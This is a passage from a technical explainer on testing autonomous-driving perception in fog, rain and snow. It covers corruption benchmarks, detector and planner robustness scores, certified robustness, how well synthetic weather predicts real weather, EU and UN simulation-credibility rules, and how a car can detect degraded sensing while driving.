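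*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on lidar and tests eight corruptions at three levels of severity. To simulate fog, it multiplies the strength of each return by exp(−2*αd*), where *α* is the fog's attenuation coefficient and *d* is the distance to the object. The factor of 2 accounts for the light crossing the fog twice. The simulation also calculates the echo from the fog itself, which replaces the original point wherever it is stronger than the weakened return. Points on a pedestrian can therefore turn into false points in mid-air. Some of the segmentation networks with the best scores on clean data were less robust than an older baseline.

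*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tests networks that combine images from cameras all round the car into a view from above. It applies eight camera corruptions, including lost frames and dead cameras, at three levels of severity. The levels were chosen so as not to destroy performance entirely, which keeps comparisons informative but means that the hardest level does not represent the worst weather a car could meet.

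All three groups have a test set called nuScenes-C. One has 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data, another has eight of lidar data only, and the third has eight of camera data only. If a supplier reports that its network keeps 80% of its accuracy "on nuScenes-C", the carmaker should ask which test set it used.

These test sets are still in use. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) takes its corruptions and its mCE from Robo3D. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the 27 corruptions by Dong and colleagues and, as they do, gives its main KITTI-C results for cars only. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) describes a newer set that applies 12 camera degradations at five levels to driving video. Its 600 corrupted clips come from only ten originals. The 60 versions of each clip show the same pedestrians, so the set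 is better suited to comparing degradations than to estimating how often a network misses people.

### Scores for cameras, lidar and both together

The nuScenes-C results by Dong and colleagues let readers compare sensor types on the same scenes. The scores are mean average precision over ten object classes, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
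|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |

Detectors that combine lidar and camera score best in every condition on the nuScenes test set, but on KITTI-C the ranking reverses in bad weather. PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar, scores 84.4 on clean data, 79.5 in fog and 52.4 in snow. Focals Conv, which also uses a camera, scores 85.9 on clean data but only 44.6 in fog and 34.8 in snow. Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on nuScenes cope better because that dataset already contains rain. The two test sets also simulate snow in lidar data by different methods. Neither table is therefore enough to support a general claim that combining sensors improves robustness.

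The snow results also conflict with the sensor grades by Zhang and colleagues, who rated falling snow as far worse for lidar than for cameras. In the nuScenes-C table, snow barely affects lidar and almost blinds the cameras. The simulation may be wrong, or the grades may describe different snow and older sensors. Only recordings from real snowfall can show which explanation is right.

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), an extended RoboBEV study, covers 33 networks and shows how much the choice of metric matters. It uses the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. On clean data, a detector called Sparse4D scored 0.54 and an older one, DETR3D, scored 0.42. Sparse4D kept only 55% of its clean score when the images were corrupted, compared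 with 71% for DETR3D. Both had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 100%, so Sparse4D's advantage disappeared on corrupted images.

Relative scores can also make a weak detector look better than it is. In that study's main table, the network that kept the largest share of its clean score, 77%, had a clean score of only 0.26. It made more errors on corrupted images than DETR3D, but its score had less room to fall. For a safety argument, the absolute score in each condition is more useful than the share kept.

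The study also found weaknesses in systems that combine cameras and lidar. With darkened images, BEVFusion scored 0.679, while a version that used only lidar scored 0.693, so the camera made the result slightly worse. Blacking out the cameras completely lowered BEVFusion's mean average precision from 68.5 to 62.5, and removing all lidar data outside a 90-degree sector in front of the car lowered it to 7.9. A carmaker that counts the cameras as a backup for lidar would need to test how the system performs when it loses lidar data in this way.

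Detectors reported in 2026 are more accurate but still lose accuracy when sensor data is corrupted. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a score of 74.9 on clean nuScenes data for a camera and lidar detector, against 68.5 for BEVFusion. Its robustness test simulated a camera that had shifted by 10 centimetres and turned by 1 degree, an error that makes a pedestrian 40 metres away appear about 70 centimetres to the side. The version with a learned alignment step lost 3.2 points on the nuScenes detection score (out of 100), and the version without it lost 5.3.

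For lidar, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested detectors on a mixture of six corruptions at level 4 of 5. Its method raised the average precision of the SECOND detector on the KITTI dataset from 62.2 to 67.1, but lowered the PointRCNN detector's score for pedestrians on the ONCE dataset from 4.2 to 3.9. These scores are out of 100, so PointRCNN was close to useless for pedestrians both before and after.

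### Models that plan a path directly

Researchers judge end-to-end driving models by the path they produce. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Wuhan University and the carmaker Great Wall Motor, compared models built on large networks that process both images and language. The comparison used 12,146 recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, whose 0-to-100 score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The five main corruptions were blur, halved brightness, motion blur, image compression and noise, each at one strength.

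| Model | Clean | Halved brightness | Mean of the five corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 80.4 | 83.9 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.9 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| NoRD, imitation training only | 76.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| DriveBase+ (Fu and colleagues' own) | 91.3 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

Scores on clean data did not reliably predict how the models ranked in bad weather. In artificial snow, the model with the better clean score did worse in 17 of the 55 possible pairs, almost a third.

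NoRD's score drops little when camera images are corrupted because it makes little use of the camera. Fu and colleagues test for this by replacing every image with plain grey and measuring how far the score falls. A planner that barely reacts to a grey image will also barely react to fog, and may not react to a pedestrian either. An assessor should ask for this simple test alongside any high robustness score.

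Planners can score well without using the sensor data because they also receive the car's own speed and movement. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) notes that this information dominates the usual measure of path error on recorded drives. The planner also never controls the car in such tests, so an error in one frame can't put the car in a worse position in the next. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports an average collision rate of 0.16% to 0.17% for its planner in artificial snow, rain and fog, against 0.30% to 0.36% for an earlier planner. The *GraphWorld* planner's rate on clean data was 0.08%, so the artificial weather still roughly doubled it.

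Some newer tests come closer to real driving. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) corrupts the text instructions that a model receives as well as its sensor data. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies camera and lidar corruptions first to recorded data, then in tests with the car's hardware, and finally in a real vehicle that drives on the corrupted input, so a late detection changes what the car does next.

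### What raises the scores

The simplest remedy is to add altered images to the training data. Michaelis and colleagues repainted each training image in the style of a random painting, which changes textures but leaves shapes recognisable. When they trained the Cityscapes detector on both the original and the repainted images, its mean score under corruption rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while its clean score barely changed (36.4 to 36.3). In the thickest artificial fog, its score rose from 18.7 to 26.2. None of the test corruptions was in the training data, which is good evidence that the gain is general.

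Training on the corruptions produces larger gains, but they generalize less. Fu and colleagues trained a planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed images. The average drop in its score under blur and dimming shrank from 2.20 points to 0.38, and it performed no worse on clean images. On corruptions not used in training, the planner gained 0.61 points in one training run, nearly all of it on motion blur, which is similar to the blur in the training data.

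When trained on only dimmed images, the planner lost about 2 points more under blur than when trained on both dimmed and blurred images. When trained on only blurred images, it stayed robust to both corruptions but lost 0.41 points on clean data. After the robust planner was trained further by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by the NAVSIM score), its loss under blur and dimming grew again by 0.46 points. It kept making progress along the road on degraded images, but its safety margin shrank. A team that tunes a network for one purpose should therefore rerun every corruption test.

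Dong and colleagues found that several ways of altering the training data hardly helped detectors that use lidar. Comparing such results requires knowing which corruptions the network was trained on. *RESBev* (2026) reports training on five corruptions, including fog, and testing on these and five others, including snow and darkness.

Larger networks and pretraining (training on other data first) also tend to help. Michaelis and colleagues replaced the image-processing part of a detector with a larger one and gained 5.0 points on clean photographs and 5.2 on corrupted ones, so corruption still lowered its score by about as many points as before. Fu and colleagues found that a planner with an 8-billion-parameter model lost 1.89 points less under blur than one with a 2-billion-parameter model, although the two also differed in their initial training.

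The larger planner takes 583 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor, while the fog example allowed 50 milliseconds for computing. At 50 km/h, the extra time would increase the stopping distance from 23 metres to just over 30, which uses up the whole detection distance even if the tracker waits for no extra frames. A robustness gain that adds this much delay could make the car less safe.

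Pretraining can also improve the average while making one condition worse. In Xie and colleagues' study, a detector called BEVDet kept an average of 53% of its clean score on corrupted data without pretraining and 56% with it. Pretraining helped with motion blur, darkness and snow, but in fog the share fell from 64% to 55%. A carmaker whose weather limits include fog but exclude snow would be better off with the version without pretraining.

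Combining sensors involves a similar trade-off. Dong and colleagues found that noise in the camera images reduced the accuracy of the detector FUTR3D by 12.9% and that of TransFusion by only 2.5%. But when they introduced errors in how lidar data is corrected for the car's own movement, TransFusion's accuracy score fell to 9.0 and FUTR3D's only to 31.9. TransFusion relies more on lidar, so it is less affected by poor images but more affected by poor lidar data. Repairing sensor data before combining it can also have mixed effects. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) reports that a repair step raised the share of accuracy a combined detector kept under six sensor failures from 80.1% to 81.4%, mostly because the detector did better when the lidar's view was restricted. When the lidar failed completely, the detector did slightly worse with the repair step than without it.

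Another approach is to let the network adapt while the car drives. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adjust about 0.1% of a model's parameters after each frame. Their method favours confident perception and compares where the model expected the car to be with where it went. It rejects any adjustment that does not improve this prediction. Averaged over the models that corruption had made worse, the method recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions. If fog raised a collision rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, reversing 30% of that increase would bring the rate down to 0.38%.

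Adaptation can also improve path accuracy while making collisions more frequent. In *RoCA* (2025), adapting a planner to low light with labelled data reduced its path error from 0.58 to 0.55 metres but raised its collision rate from 0.15% to 0.23%. Under motion blur, the same approach cut the collision rate from 0.37% to 0.12%. Adaptation during use also raises a question for approval, because the network on the road is no longer exactly the one the authority assessed.

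### What a mathematical guarantee covers

The results of a corruption test apply only to the images tested. Researchers have also developed methods that prove a network's answer cannot change for any input within a defined range, a guarantee called certified robustness.

Randomised smoothing works by voting. Software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs a classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the winning answer has a probability of at least *p*, which is more than one half. Then no change to the original image smaller than

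*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes in pixel values. In practice, the software estimates *p* from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.58. A colour image of 1,600 by 900 pixels has 4.3 million values. A change of size 0.58 spread evenly over all of them alters each by less than a tenth of one brightness level. Haze that brightens every value by 0.1 is a change of size 208, more than 350 times the size the guarantee covers. Randomised smoothing is therefore better suited to small, malicious changes than to weather. It also needs many runs of the network for every image, which is difficult in a moving car.

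Formal verification can deal with larger changes if a formula describes them. A simple formula for haze mixes each pixel value *x* with white:

*x*(*h*) = (1 − *h*) *x* + *h*

Here *h* is the haze level, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for pure white. As *h* rises from 0 to 0.3, the pixel value of a dark coat rises from 0.1 to 0.37. The verification software carries such ranges through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest possible score for the "person" box. If that score is still above the threshold, the network detects the woman at every haze level up to 0.3, including levels between those an ordinary test would sample. The same method works for changes in brightness. If the calculated ranges become too wide, which happens more easily in large networks, the software can't prove whether the network would detect her throughout the range.

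The proof applies to one image, one version of the network and one formula. It doesn't cover another pedestrian, or the next frame, in which the woman has moved. If the proof only has to show that the network's answer stays the same, a network that misses her on a clear day can pass by missing her at every haze level.

The formula also applies the same haze level to near and distant objects, whereas in real fog the share of white light grows with distance *d* as 1 − exp(−3*d*/*V*), where *V* is the visibility. With 50 metres of visibility, the haze level reaches 0.3 at only 6 metres. At 30 metres, where the car needs to detect the woman, it is 0.83. A robustness proof up to 0.3 would therefore cover her only within about 6 metres, when the car is far too close to stop from 50 km/h.

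The word "certified" can mislead here, because no authority is involved. The company that built the network can produce the certificate on its own, by a calculation about the network and a set of inputs. The certificate does not replace type approval. A manufacturer can include a robustness proof in its safety case, but must then show that the haze levels in the proof correspond to the fog and distances the car will encounter.

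## Checking whether artificial corruptions predict performance in real weather

A pedestrian detector might keep 80% of its score on clean images in artificial fog at severity level 2, but this supports a safety argument only if the detector does about as well in real fog of similar density. Engineers can check this by running the same network in both kinds of fog and comparing the results. The published comparisons disagree, partly because "artificial fog" can mean anything from a grey filter to a detailed optical simulation.

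### What simple filters leave out

Like the haze formula in robustness proofs, the fog filter in ImageNet-C ignores distance. On average it fades a pedestrian 5 metres away as much as one 60 metres away. In real fog with 50 metres of visibility, the nearer pedestrian keeps 74% of her contrast and the farther one less than 3%. The filter therefore fades nearby people too much and distant people, whom the car needs to detect early, too little. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such algorithmic effects from physically grounded simulations, in which distance, the shape of the scene and the lighting determine how the fog looks.

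A filter that draws rain streaks leaves out reflections on the wet road and drops on the lens. These drops can blur the same part of the image for many frames in a row. The "rainfog" condition in DriveWeather, a synthetic dataset from *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025), combines an overcast sky, rain streaks, wet streets, drops on the lens and fog. Such combinations matter because a detector might cope with fog or a wet lens alone, but miss a pedestrian in fog if a drop covers her just as she comes into view.

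Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, note that real fog also means fewer vehicles and pedestrians, which affects some scores even if the detector behaves identically. Suppose the detector produces one false "person" box in every ten images. If those ten images contain 20 people and it finds them all, 95% of its person boxes are right. If they contain only two people, the share falls to 67%. Adding artificial fog to images of a busy summer street gives the first figure, and images from a real foggy morning might give the second.

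### Comparing the sources of evidence

Engineers can choose among six main sources of evidence, and the more realistic ones generally give them less control over the weather.

| Source | Realism | Control of severity | Cost | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters | Low; ignore distance | Exact, but usually without physical units | Very low | Carried over from clear images |
| Physics-based rendering | Fading with distance is realistic; road and traffic often stay as on a clear day | Metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour | Low | Carried over or exact |
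| Generative models | Can add wet roads and glare | Imprecise | Low | Wrong if the model alters or removes a person |
| Fog and rain chambers | Real droplets and sensors, short distances | Measured continuously | High | Known target positions |
| Test tracks | Real vehicles and longer distances | Measured, but wind disturbs it | High | Known target positions |
| Public roads | Complete | None | Very high for rare weather | Made by hand or software, often uncertain |

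CEREMA, a French public research agency, has one of the best-known chambers, which is 30 metres long. According to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), its instruments measure droplet size, as well as visibility from 5 to 1,000 metres once a second. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) used the chamber to compare cameras in two kinds of fog, with droplets averaging 2 and 6 micrometres in diameter. Testing in both is sensible because fogs with the same visibility can affect a sensor differently, as can showers with the same rain rate.

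The chamber's length seriously limits which scenes it can reproduce. The pedestrian in the fog example, 30 metres from the car, would stand against the far wall, and the one 78 metres away on the motorway wouldn't fit. Engineers could recreate the first pedestrian's contrast and apparent size by placing a two-thirds-size dummy at 20 metres and thickening the fog until visibility fell to 33 metres. That works for a camera in even daylight, but at night the thicker fog would scatter more of the headlamps' light back into the lens.

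Test tracks allow longer distances. Zhang and colleagues list a Korean proving ground with 600 metres of four-lane road and adjustable rain, fog, snow, lighting and dirt. For *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the Virginia Smart Roads in the United States. They photographed a red car and a dummy pedestrian from 4 to 250 metres away, in clear daylight and in artificial rain of 64 millimetres an hour, both by day and at night. The 1,231 images have measured distances but cover only one car, one dummy and one rain rate.

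Sprinklers don't produce even rain. *REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from an outdoor track in Germany with nominal rain rates of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour. The lightest rain covered up to 112 metres and the heaviest only 28. In the lightest rain, the measured rate varied between 8 and 14 millimetres an hour over the first 80 metres, then dropped below 2. If a lidar detects a target at 112 metres, its beam has therefore passed through more than 30 metres of almost dry air, and its range in real rain would probably be shorter.

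Only public roads combine real weather with real traffic, but researchers cannot choose the weather there. *FogDrive* (2026) points out that they can record the fog's severity, but that traffic and lighting change along with it. Two datasets from the early 2020s are still in use. Seeing Through Fog includes camera and lidar recordings. ACDC contains images of fog, rain, snow and night with a class label for every pixel, and pairs them with clear-weather views of the same places, which most real-weather datasets lack.

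Other collections are small or uneven. Taylor and colleagues report that Foggy Driving has only 101 images. They used another dataset, DAWN, for its real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. According to *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), BDD100K has 100,000 driving images but relatively few in fog. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) presents a newer and more systematic dataset. Its developers drove a car with five cameras on campus, highway, residential and rural routes, each in fog, rain, snow, direct sun, low light and darkness. A campus drive in good light makes 25 scenarios in total. This design helps separate the effect of weather from that of location, although the developers describe the dataset as small-scale.

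### The same networks in artificial and real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They used segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, all trained on clear street scenes from Cityscapes. They tested each network on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity level 3 and on real weather from ACDC, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

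| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

In a linear fit, performance on artificial snow accounts for 75% of the variance between networks in real snow, but the share for fog is only 12% (both figures are squared correlations). Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. The brightness corruption predicted performance at night only weakly, which is unsurprising because it makes images lighter.

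Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to collect real-world images. Their fog result contradicts this for anyone whose weather limits include fog. A correlation also shows only whether networks that do better in one test do better in the other. If every network lost twice as much accuracy in real fog as in artificial fog, the correlation could still be perfect, but a carmaker that relied on the artificial test would set its speed limit too high.

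Part of the overall agreement may also arise because better networks tend to score higher on any test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) allowed for this by comparing "effective robustness", a network's accuracy beyond what its clean score would predict. Robustness to some artificial changes predicted robustness to certain natural ones fairly well, but none correlated highly with all of them. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions are much more predictive than others. A team could therefore choose its corruptions by how well they predict performance on a small set of real recordings, as long as it checks the choice on other recordings.

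Mohamed and Huang found that detectors that performed better in artificial fog performed slightly worse in real fog. They trained one group of detectors on clear images from the Waymo driving dataset, another on the same images with artificial fog at 150 metres of visibility, and a third with fog at five levels from 50 to 300 metres. In artificial fog, both fog-trained groups beat the clear-weather group. On 1,140 real foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, the clear-weather group had the highest mean average precision, at 6.5 out of 100, compared with 6.3 for the group trained at one fog level and 5.9 for the group trained at five. When they repeated the test with a fog simulation from other researchers, fog training again brought no gain over clear-weather training.

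These scores are all too low for any of the detectors to be usable. The real images also came from different cameras and streets, so fog explains only part of the failure. Detectors trained on about 800 of the real foggy images reached 25.5 on the images held back for testing. Training on artificial fog first raised scores slightly, by up to 1.2 points when the second stage, on real fog, used a tenfold higher learning rate. But a carmaker that chose its detector by the artificial fog score would have chosen one of the worse ones.

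The result also casts doubt on *FogDrive*'s finding, from tests in simulated fog, that training on several fog densities works better than training on one. When Mohamed and Huang tested detectors in real fog, those trained on several densities did worst.

Realistic-looking images are not enough to ensure that artificial corruptions predict performance in real weather. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, one from their own simulation and one from an older method. The viewers found the new fog more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. Yet detectors trained first on either kind of simulated fog and then on real fog performed about equally well. *FogDrive* also reports that two standard measures of image quality did not predict detection performance. A simulation vendor's side-by-side pictures are therefore weak evidence that a detector will behave the same way in simulated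 and real weather.

### Mistakes that make a network look better than it is

Testing on the kind of corruption used in training is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the same software can produce both sets of images. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) added fog to Waymo images for both training and evaluation, and reports that recall (the share of objects found) improved by about 15%. Some of this gain may come from learning how the simulator renders fog, as Mohamed and Huang's detectors seem to have done. A team should reserve at least one simulation method and some real fog images for testing only. It should also split the real images by scene, as Mohamed and Huang did, so that frames from one scene don't appear in both training and testing.

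If a labeller overlooks a pedestrian in bad visibility, the test doesn't count it as an error when the detector misses that pedestrian too. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) relied on synthetic fog because objects in real fog are hard to label reliably in three dimensions. Labelling with a large AI model, as in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, saves time, but the model may miss the same people as the detector under test.

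Raisuddin and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty because their targets stood at fixed positions. They drew boxes around the targets and had software label nearly every other lidar point above the road as rain. This works on an empty track, but the software would also have labelled an unexpected object, such as a dog, as rain. They also copied the radar labels from the nearest lidar points, so an error in the lidar labels would carry over to the radar labels.

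Small samples are the third common problem. If a real fog test contains 100 pedestrians and the network misses 10, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 5% and 18%. Even if the network missed none, the test would show only that the rate is probably below 3%, whereas the example requirement allows one late or missing track in 1,000 encounters.

### Matching severity levels to measured weather

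Severity labels such as "light" are not comparable across simulations. The mildest fog in the Waymo study, labelled "light", has a thickness *β* of 0.03, which gives 100 metres of visibility. This is denser than the thickest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, which gives 150 metres.

The first step in calibration is to express every severity level in the units of the weather limit. For fog, a laser can provide the measurement. If its power at the receiver is *P*₀ in clear air and *P* in fog, and the beam travels a distance *L*, then

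*β* = ln(*P*₀ / *P*) / *L*

If 55% of the light crosses a 10-metre path, *β* is 0.06 per metre and visibility is 50 metres. *SynFog* (2024) used a laser in this way as fog cleared from a small chamber, photographing a colour chart once a second and rendering the same scene at each measured density. Comparing the colours tested how well the simulation reproduced the fog's appearance, but it couldn't show whether a detector would find a pedestrian.

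A team without weather measurements can still compare the statistics of artificial and real images. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, accepts an artificial rain or snow level only if selected statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those in real images. It warns that this checks appearance and doesn't show whether networks would rank the same in real weather.

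The second step is to compare detection distances, with the same camera, network and dummy in real and artificial fog. Jiang and colleagues offer a definition that takes account of scatter. They multiply the confidence of each detection by how well its box overlaps the true one, call the result *y*, and define the reliable distance as

*D* = the largest distance *x* at which P( *y* > *y*₀ ) > *p*₀

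The engineer chooses the required quality *y*₀ and probability *p*₀. For safety work, the team should use the distance up to which the condition holds without a gap, because the original formula would give at least 50 metres even if detection failed between 30 and 40 metres and recovered at 50. The team should also apply the car's own confidence threshold, which Jiang and colleagues left out.

Here are invented results for the comparison. Each speed is the highest from which the car can stop in time, assuming the same reaction time and braking as before.

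| Visibility | Detection distance in real fog | Detection distance in artificial fog | Top speed from real fog | Top speed from artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 18 m | 19 m | 43 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 40 m | 24 m | 27 m | 51 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 50 m | 30 m | 36 m | 58 km/h | 65 km/h |

A carmaker that trusted the artificial fog would allow 65 km/h at 50 metres of visibility, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. The team could improve the simulation, or it could cut every simulated distance by 20%, which would bring all three below the measured distances. The error grows as the fog thins, so the team can't assume a 20% cut would be enough at 100 metres of visibility.

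The third step is to record the conditions in which the simulation is valid. In this example, they would be uniform daytime fog with 30 to 50 metres of visibility, an upright adult-sized dummy up to 30 metres away, and this particular camera and network. Published simulations can rest on similarly narrow evidence. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) notes that an earlier lidar fog model was designed only to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre chamber. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) presents a rain model that takes a rain rate as input, but compares the result with a real rainy scene only by eye.

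Testing in rain requires more closely spaced measurements than testing in fog. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) tested detectors in rendered rain of up to 200 millimetres an hour and in fog with visibility down to 30 metres. Detection worsened roughly linearly as the fog thickened but varied erratically with the rain rate. A team can therefore estimate performance between two measured fog levels with some confidence, but good results at 10 and 50 millimetres of rain an hour don't guarantee one at 25.

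### What approval authorities require of a simulation

EU law requires much of this checking from any manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence. Part 4 of Annex III to the European Commission's 2022 regulation sets out a credibility assessment, which must define the "envelope" in which the simulation tool can support approval. The Commission's March 2026 amendment left this part unchanged. Running a network on corrupted recordings fits the regulation's definition of open-loop testing, in which the virtual environment doesn't respond to what the car does.

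The manufacturer must justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results. It can validate the weather and sensor models separately or together, and the regulation lists detection rate as a possible measure. The manufacturer must also find out which inputs affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty of the output and add safety margins where necessary. In the fog example, the 20% cut would be such a margin. If the simulation places raindrops at random, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly. It must document all this in a "simulation handbook" and keep every version of the tool that produced evidence for approval.

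One provision requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the tool to perform the same way outside them, which looks hard to satisfy for weather. Because rain affects detection erratically, the safest reading is to claim nothing beyond the measured range.

The UN rules take a similar approach. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to document a simulation tool's limits, estimate its numerical errors and explain any discrepancy with real results. It sets no minimum level of realism, but the simulation's quality must be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and so gains from strict requirements, but the account is consistent with other documents. A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations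 of each simulation toolchain. The UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, also has an annex on the credibility of simulation.

An explanatory proposal from the European Commission, listed by GlobalAutoRegs in April 2026, would let authorities use simulation for their own confirmatory tests too, within the toolchain's scope and capability. A physical check would be more convincing for fog. The EU rules let the authority test the complete tool physically. It could pick a visibility within the claimed range that the manufacturer had not used for calibration, such as 45 metres, and compare the detection distance in a fog chamber with the simulated one.

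## Detecting degraded perception while driving and responding in time

Measured detection distances protect a pedestrian only if the car can recognise the conditions it is driving in. The car in the example is allowed to drive at 50 km/h when visibility is 50 metres. If fog cuts visibility to 30 metres and the car keeps its speed, the network detects the woman in the dark coat from 18 metres, and the car hits her at about 28 km/h. A more robust network would detect her from farther away, but in dense enough fog it too would miss her without any sign of the failure.

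Manufacturers therefore add degradation detection, which runs alongside the perception network and recognises when sensing becomes too poor for what the car is doing. It can monitor the sensor's surface, the air ahead or the network's behaviour.

### How a car can tell that its sensing is poor

Mud on a camera lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene behind it moves. Software detects a blocked lens by dividing the image into tiles and measuring how sharp each one is and how much it changes as the car drives. A tile that stays blurred for several seconds while its neighbours change is probably blocked. This method doesn't work in a parked car, and a plain tunnel wall or a snow-covered field can cause a false alarm. The blocked share of the image is a poor measure of the danger, because a drop covering 2% of the image can hide everyone on the near kerb. Lidar allows a simpler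 test, since dirt on its window sends back an echo from almost zero distance.

Fog can leave the lens clean, so the car has to measure the air instead. One method compares the contrast of similar objects at two distances. If the brightness difference between a white lane marking and the asphalt is *C*₁ at distance *d*₁ and *C*₂ at the longer distance *d*₂, the thickness of the fog is

*β* = ln(*C*₁ / *C*₂) / (*d*₂ − *d*₁)

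With a difference of 0.300 at 10 metres and 0.165 at 20 metres, *β* is 0.06 per metre, which gives a visibility of 50 metres. The result is sensitive to small errors. If noise raises the second reading to 0.180, the estimate becomes 59 metres, and the car's maximum speed rises from 58 to 64 km/h under the assumptions behind the fog limit. The method needs even daylight and clean markings. It also measures only the air between the car and the markings, so it detects a fog bank only after the car has entered it. Weather services and messages from vehicles ahead can warn the car earlier, but they are less precise about the next 50 metres.

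A vehicle can detect degraded perception by comparing the outputs of different kinds of sensors. Suppose radar tracks twelve vehicles ahead over a minute, and the camera network, which normally detects at least eleven of them, detects only seven. One of the two has a problem, and it is more likely to be the camera if the sun is low. This comparison doesn't work on an empty road, and it can miss a problem that affects both sensors, such as heavy snow.

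With a detailed map, a car can do a similar check using a single camera. If the network usually detects a particular road sign from 90 metres but today detects it from 40, the car has in effect measured its own detection distance. A sign is brighter and easier to recognise than a person in a dark coat, so the car would need a cautious way to estimate the detection distance for a person from the distance for a sign.

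Another approach is to estimate uncertainty by training several networks separately and comparing their outputs. If five networks give a patch of the image "person" scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.30 and 0.20, the average is 0.60, but the wide spread is a warning that a single score of 0.60 would not give. Ovadia and colleagues found that such ensembles performed best on distorted images in most of their tests, and that about five networks were enough. Running five networks takes roughly five times the computing, and the spread gives no warning if all five miss the same pedestrian.

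Software can also measure how unfamiliar an image is. The network condenses each image into a list of numbers, *z*, that describes its content. If *μ* is the average of these lists over the training data and Σ describes how they normally vary together, the distance from familiar data is

*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Engineers might set the alarm threshold so that 99% of ordinary clear images fall below it. The alarm can still go off for an unfamiliar but harmless image, such as one of a bright pink lorry in full sun. It is worse if the alarm misses a dangerous image, which can happen when a team adds thousands of foggy images to its training data. Fog then becomes familiar and *D* falls, even though dense fog still hides the pedestrian. Retraining that improves the network can therefore weaken its alarm, so the team has to set the threshold again after each new version.

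### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the software checks the camera once a second, and sensing is too poor to rely on during 1% of driving time. Each check catches 95% of the poor seconds and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In ten hours of driving, the software produces 342 correct flags and 356 false ones. A driver who gets a warning for every flag would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

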